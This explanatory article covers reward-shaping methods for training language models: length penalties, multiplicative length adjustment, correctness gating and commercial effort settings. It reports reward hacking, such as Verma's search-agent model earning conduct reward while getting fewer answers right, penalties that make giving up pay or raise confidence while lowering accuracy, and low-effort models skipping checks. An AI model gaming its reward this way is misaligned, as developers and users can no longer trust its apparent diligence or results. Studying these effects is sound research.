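A length correction that works on average can still fail when someone uses the score to choose between answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across a collection of chat prompts, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and on grade-school mathematics all five models favoured longer ones. These biases cancelled out in the overall figure, but they still matter in training, which compares a policy's answers to the same prompt.

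### When a length penalty pays for giving up

A developer can instead subtract points for length during training:

reward = R − λ × length.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.1 points for every 1,000 tokens it writes. A serious attempt at a hard problem takes 4,000 tokens, while giving up takes 100. If *p* is the chance of success, the attempt has an expected reward of *p* − 0.4 and giving up has a reward of −0.01. The attempt has the higher expected reward only if *p* exceeds 39%. Without the length penalty, it would have the higher expected reward whenever *p* was above zero.

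GRPO can make this worse because it compares responses to the same problem. If all of them are wrong, only their length distinguishes them, so the shortest is treated as the best.

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that their length penalty stopped the reward from improving in two of the three settings. In the third, it reduced the average answer length from 94 tokens to 72, which was still longer than before training, and judges preferred the model trained without the penalty.

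Lamparth and colleagues tested a moderate penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with four runs at each strength. The table compares no penalty with the strongest.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
| Right answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |

With a length penalty in training, answers became a sixth shorter, but the model became less accurate and more confident. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for this effect, in which removing one bias from the reward redirects training towards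 another. Hedges make answers longer and tend to lower reward model scores, so dropping them both reduces the penalty and raises the score. That may explain the increased confidence, but the experiment doesn't show why the model also got more answers wrong.

A length penalty might also encourage models to flatter users by agreeing with them. Language models replied to Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and the replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, the training runs showed no significant increase in flattery.

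Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring confidence and flattery as well as length.

Li and colleagues avoid the incentive to give up by multiplying instead of subtracting:

reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length),

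where the average is over the policy's responses to the same prompt. A wrong answer that scores 0 still scores 0 however short it is. With their chosen α of 0.33, a right answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward. When they subtracted a penalty instead, the policy quickly shortened its answers and got worse at the task, whichever strength they tried.

Multiplying worked much better. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model got 60.1% on the 2024 AIME with 7,923 tokens per problem, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens after ordinary training. In the chat experiment, the larger model scored 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, half as long as those after ordinary training. Most of the extra text was evidently not needed for the higher score.

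The method relies on a low-effort answer earning almost nothing, which isn't true of many evaluators. Suppose an evaluator accepts a 100-token hedge 60% of the time and a 700-token attempt 70% of the time, and the average response is 400 tokens long. The attempt has the higher expected reward before the adjustment, but afterwards the hedge earns 0.55 and the attempt 0.44.

Some developers apply the length penalty only to right answers, so that giving up earns nothing, but this can still reduce accuracy on easy problems. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, one such method reduced accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, from 87.2% to 60.5%, with no loss on the much harder AIME. A likely reason is that all the sampled answers to an easy problem are right, so their rewards again differ only by length, and the policy keeps shortening its reasoning until it makes mistakes.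 Li and colleagues leave out any group of responses that all earn full marks.

### Paying for good conduct only when the answer is right

Correctness gating applies the same idea to other secondary rewards, and pays them only when the main answer is correct. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes why it seemed necessary while training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The original reward was

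reward = F1 + B,

where F1 is the overlap between the words of the answer and those of a reference answer, from 0 to 1. *B* stands for conduct. It added points for answers that used words from the retrieved passages, and subtracted points for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

After 500 training steps, 26.8% of the model's answers matched the reference exactly. By step 1,000, the reward had reached about 0.50 and about 88% of answers appeared to draw on the retrieved text, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The model earned reward for behaving like a careful researcher while getting fewer answers right. Around step 1,302, its responses became extremely long and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

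Medical rubrics that add up their points have the same flaw, since easy criteria can make up for a wrong decision. Verma's new reward was

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × B.

The table compares the two rewards for an answer with a conduct score of 0.5.

| F1 | Original reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 (partly right) | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1 (right) | 1.50 | 1.37 |

Under the new reward, a wrong answer with good conduct earns nothing, whereas it originally earned as much as a partly right answer without good conduct. Verma prefers this smooth gate to an all-or-nothing one, partly to keep the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward, because it only compares scores, but the smooth gate does give some credit for conduct when an answer is nearly right.

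Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped after the change. In a later comparison, a run without the gate kept going but declined. A run rewarded only for F1, with no conduct score, did worse. It collapsed after about 600 steps and made many pointless searches, so the secondary rewards seemed useful.

It is unclear how much the gate improved the final model. Two tests of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not been able to reconcile them. Only the first is higher than the 26.8% that the original reward reached early on, and the tests may not be comparable. The best version also included a separate technique for stabilising training.

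A gate needs a checkable answer. Verma had reference answers, but many tasks have none. If a judge model decides whether the gate opens, its errors also affect the secondary rewards. The policy must also succeed sometimes, because when F1 is almost always 0, the gate rarely opens and the conduct score has little effect. For such tasks, Verma suggests first training the model on worked examples or easier problems.

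Another drawback of this formula is that the gate switches off the penalties as well as the bonuses, so a wrong answer after 20 repetitive searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. Gating only the bonuses would keep the penalty for wasted searches, but it would also make a quick failure score better than a thorough one, as a length penalty does.

### Effort settings and the length of replies

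Users of commercial models can now choose how much effort to pay for. According to Docker, whose software connects to models from several companies, OpenAI's effort levels run from "none" to "max", and those for Google's Gemini 3 run from "minimal" to "high". OpenAI also introduced a separate verbosity setting with GPT-5 in 2025, which adjusts the length of the reply.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes effort as how much work the model does, including how many files it reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets before checking in with the user. Anthropic trained the models to behave differently at each level. At lower levels, a model tends to ask the user for more context instead of using tokens to find it. These questions may look like needless deferral, but the user has chosen a setting that encourages them.

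Whether effort also changes the length of the reply depends on the model. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* says the setting applies to every token the model produces, whether in thinking, tool use or the reply. But it barely changes reply length on Claude Fable 5.2, and it doesn't reliably shorten replies on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tells developers to ask for shorter or longer replies in the prompt instead. Users of these models can therefore largely control the amount of work and the length of the reply separately.

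With long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early when set to low effort. For coding, Anthropic advises raising the effort level if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and switching to a more capable model if it clearly tried and still got the answer wrong.

The extra tokens used at a higher level aren't necessarily useful. Anthropic watches for overthinking during training because it makes the models less effective, and warns that the highest setting on Fable 5.2 often brings only a small gain over the one below. Users pay as much per token for thinking as for the reply. It is much harder for them to tell whether another page of reasoning contributed to the answer than to check whether an agent ran the tests or opened the right file.
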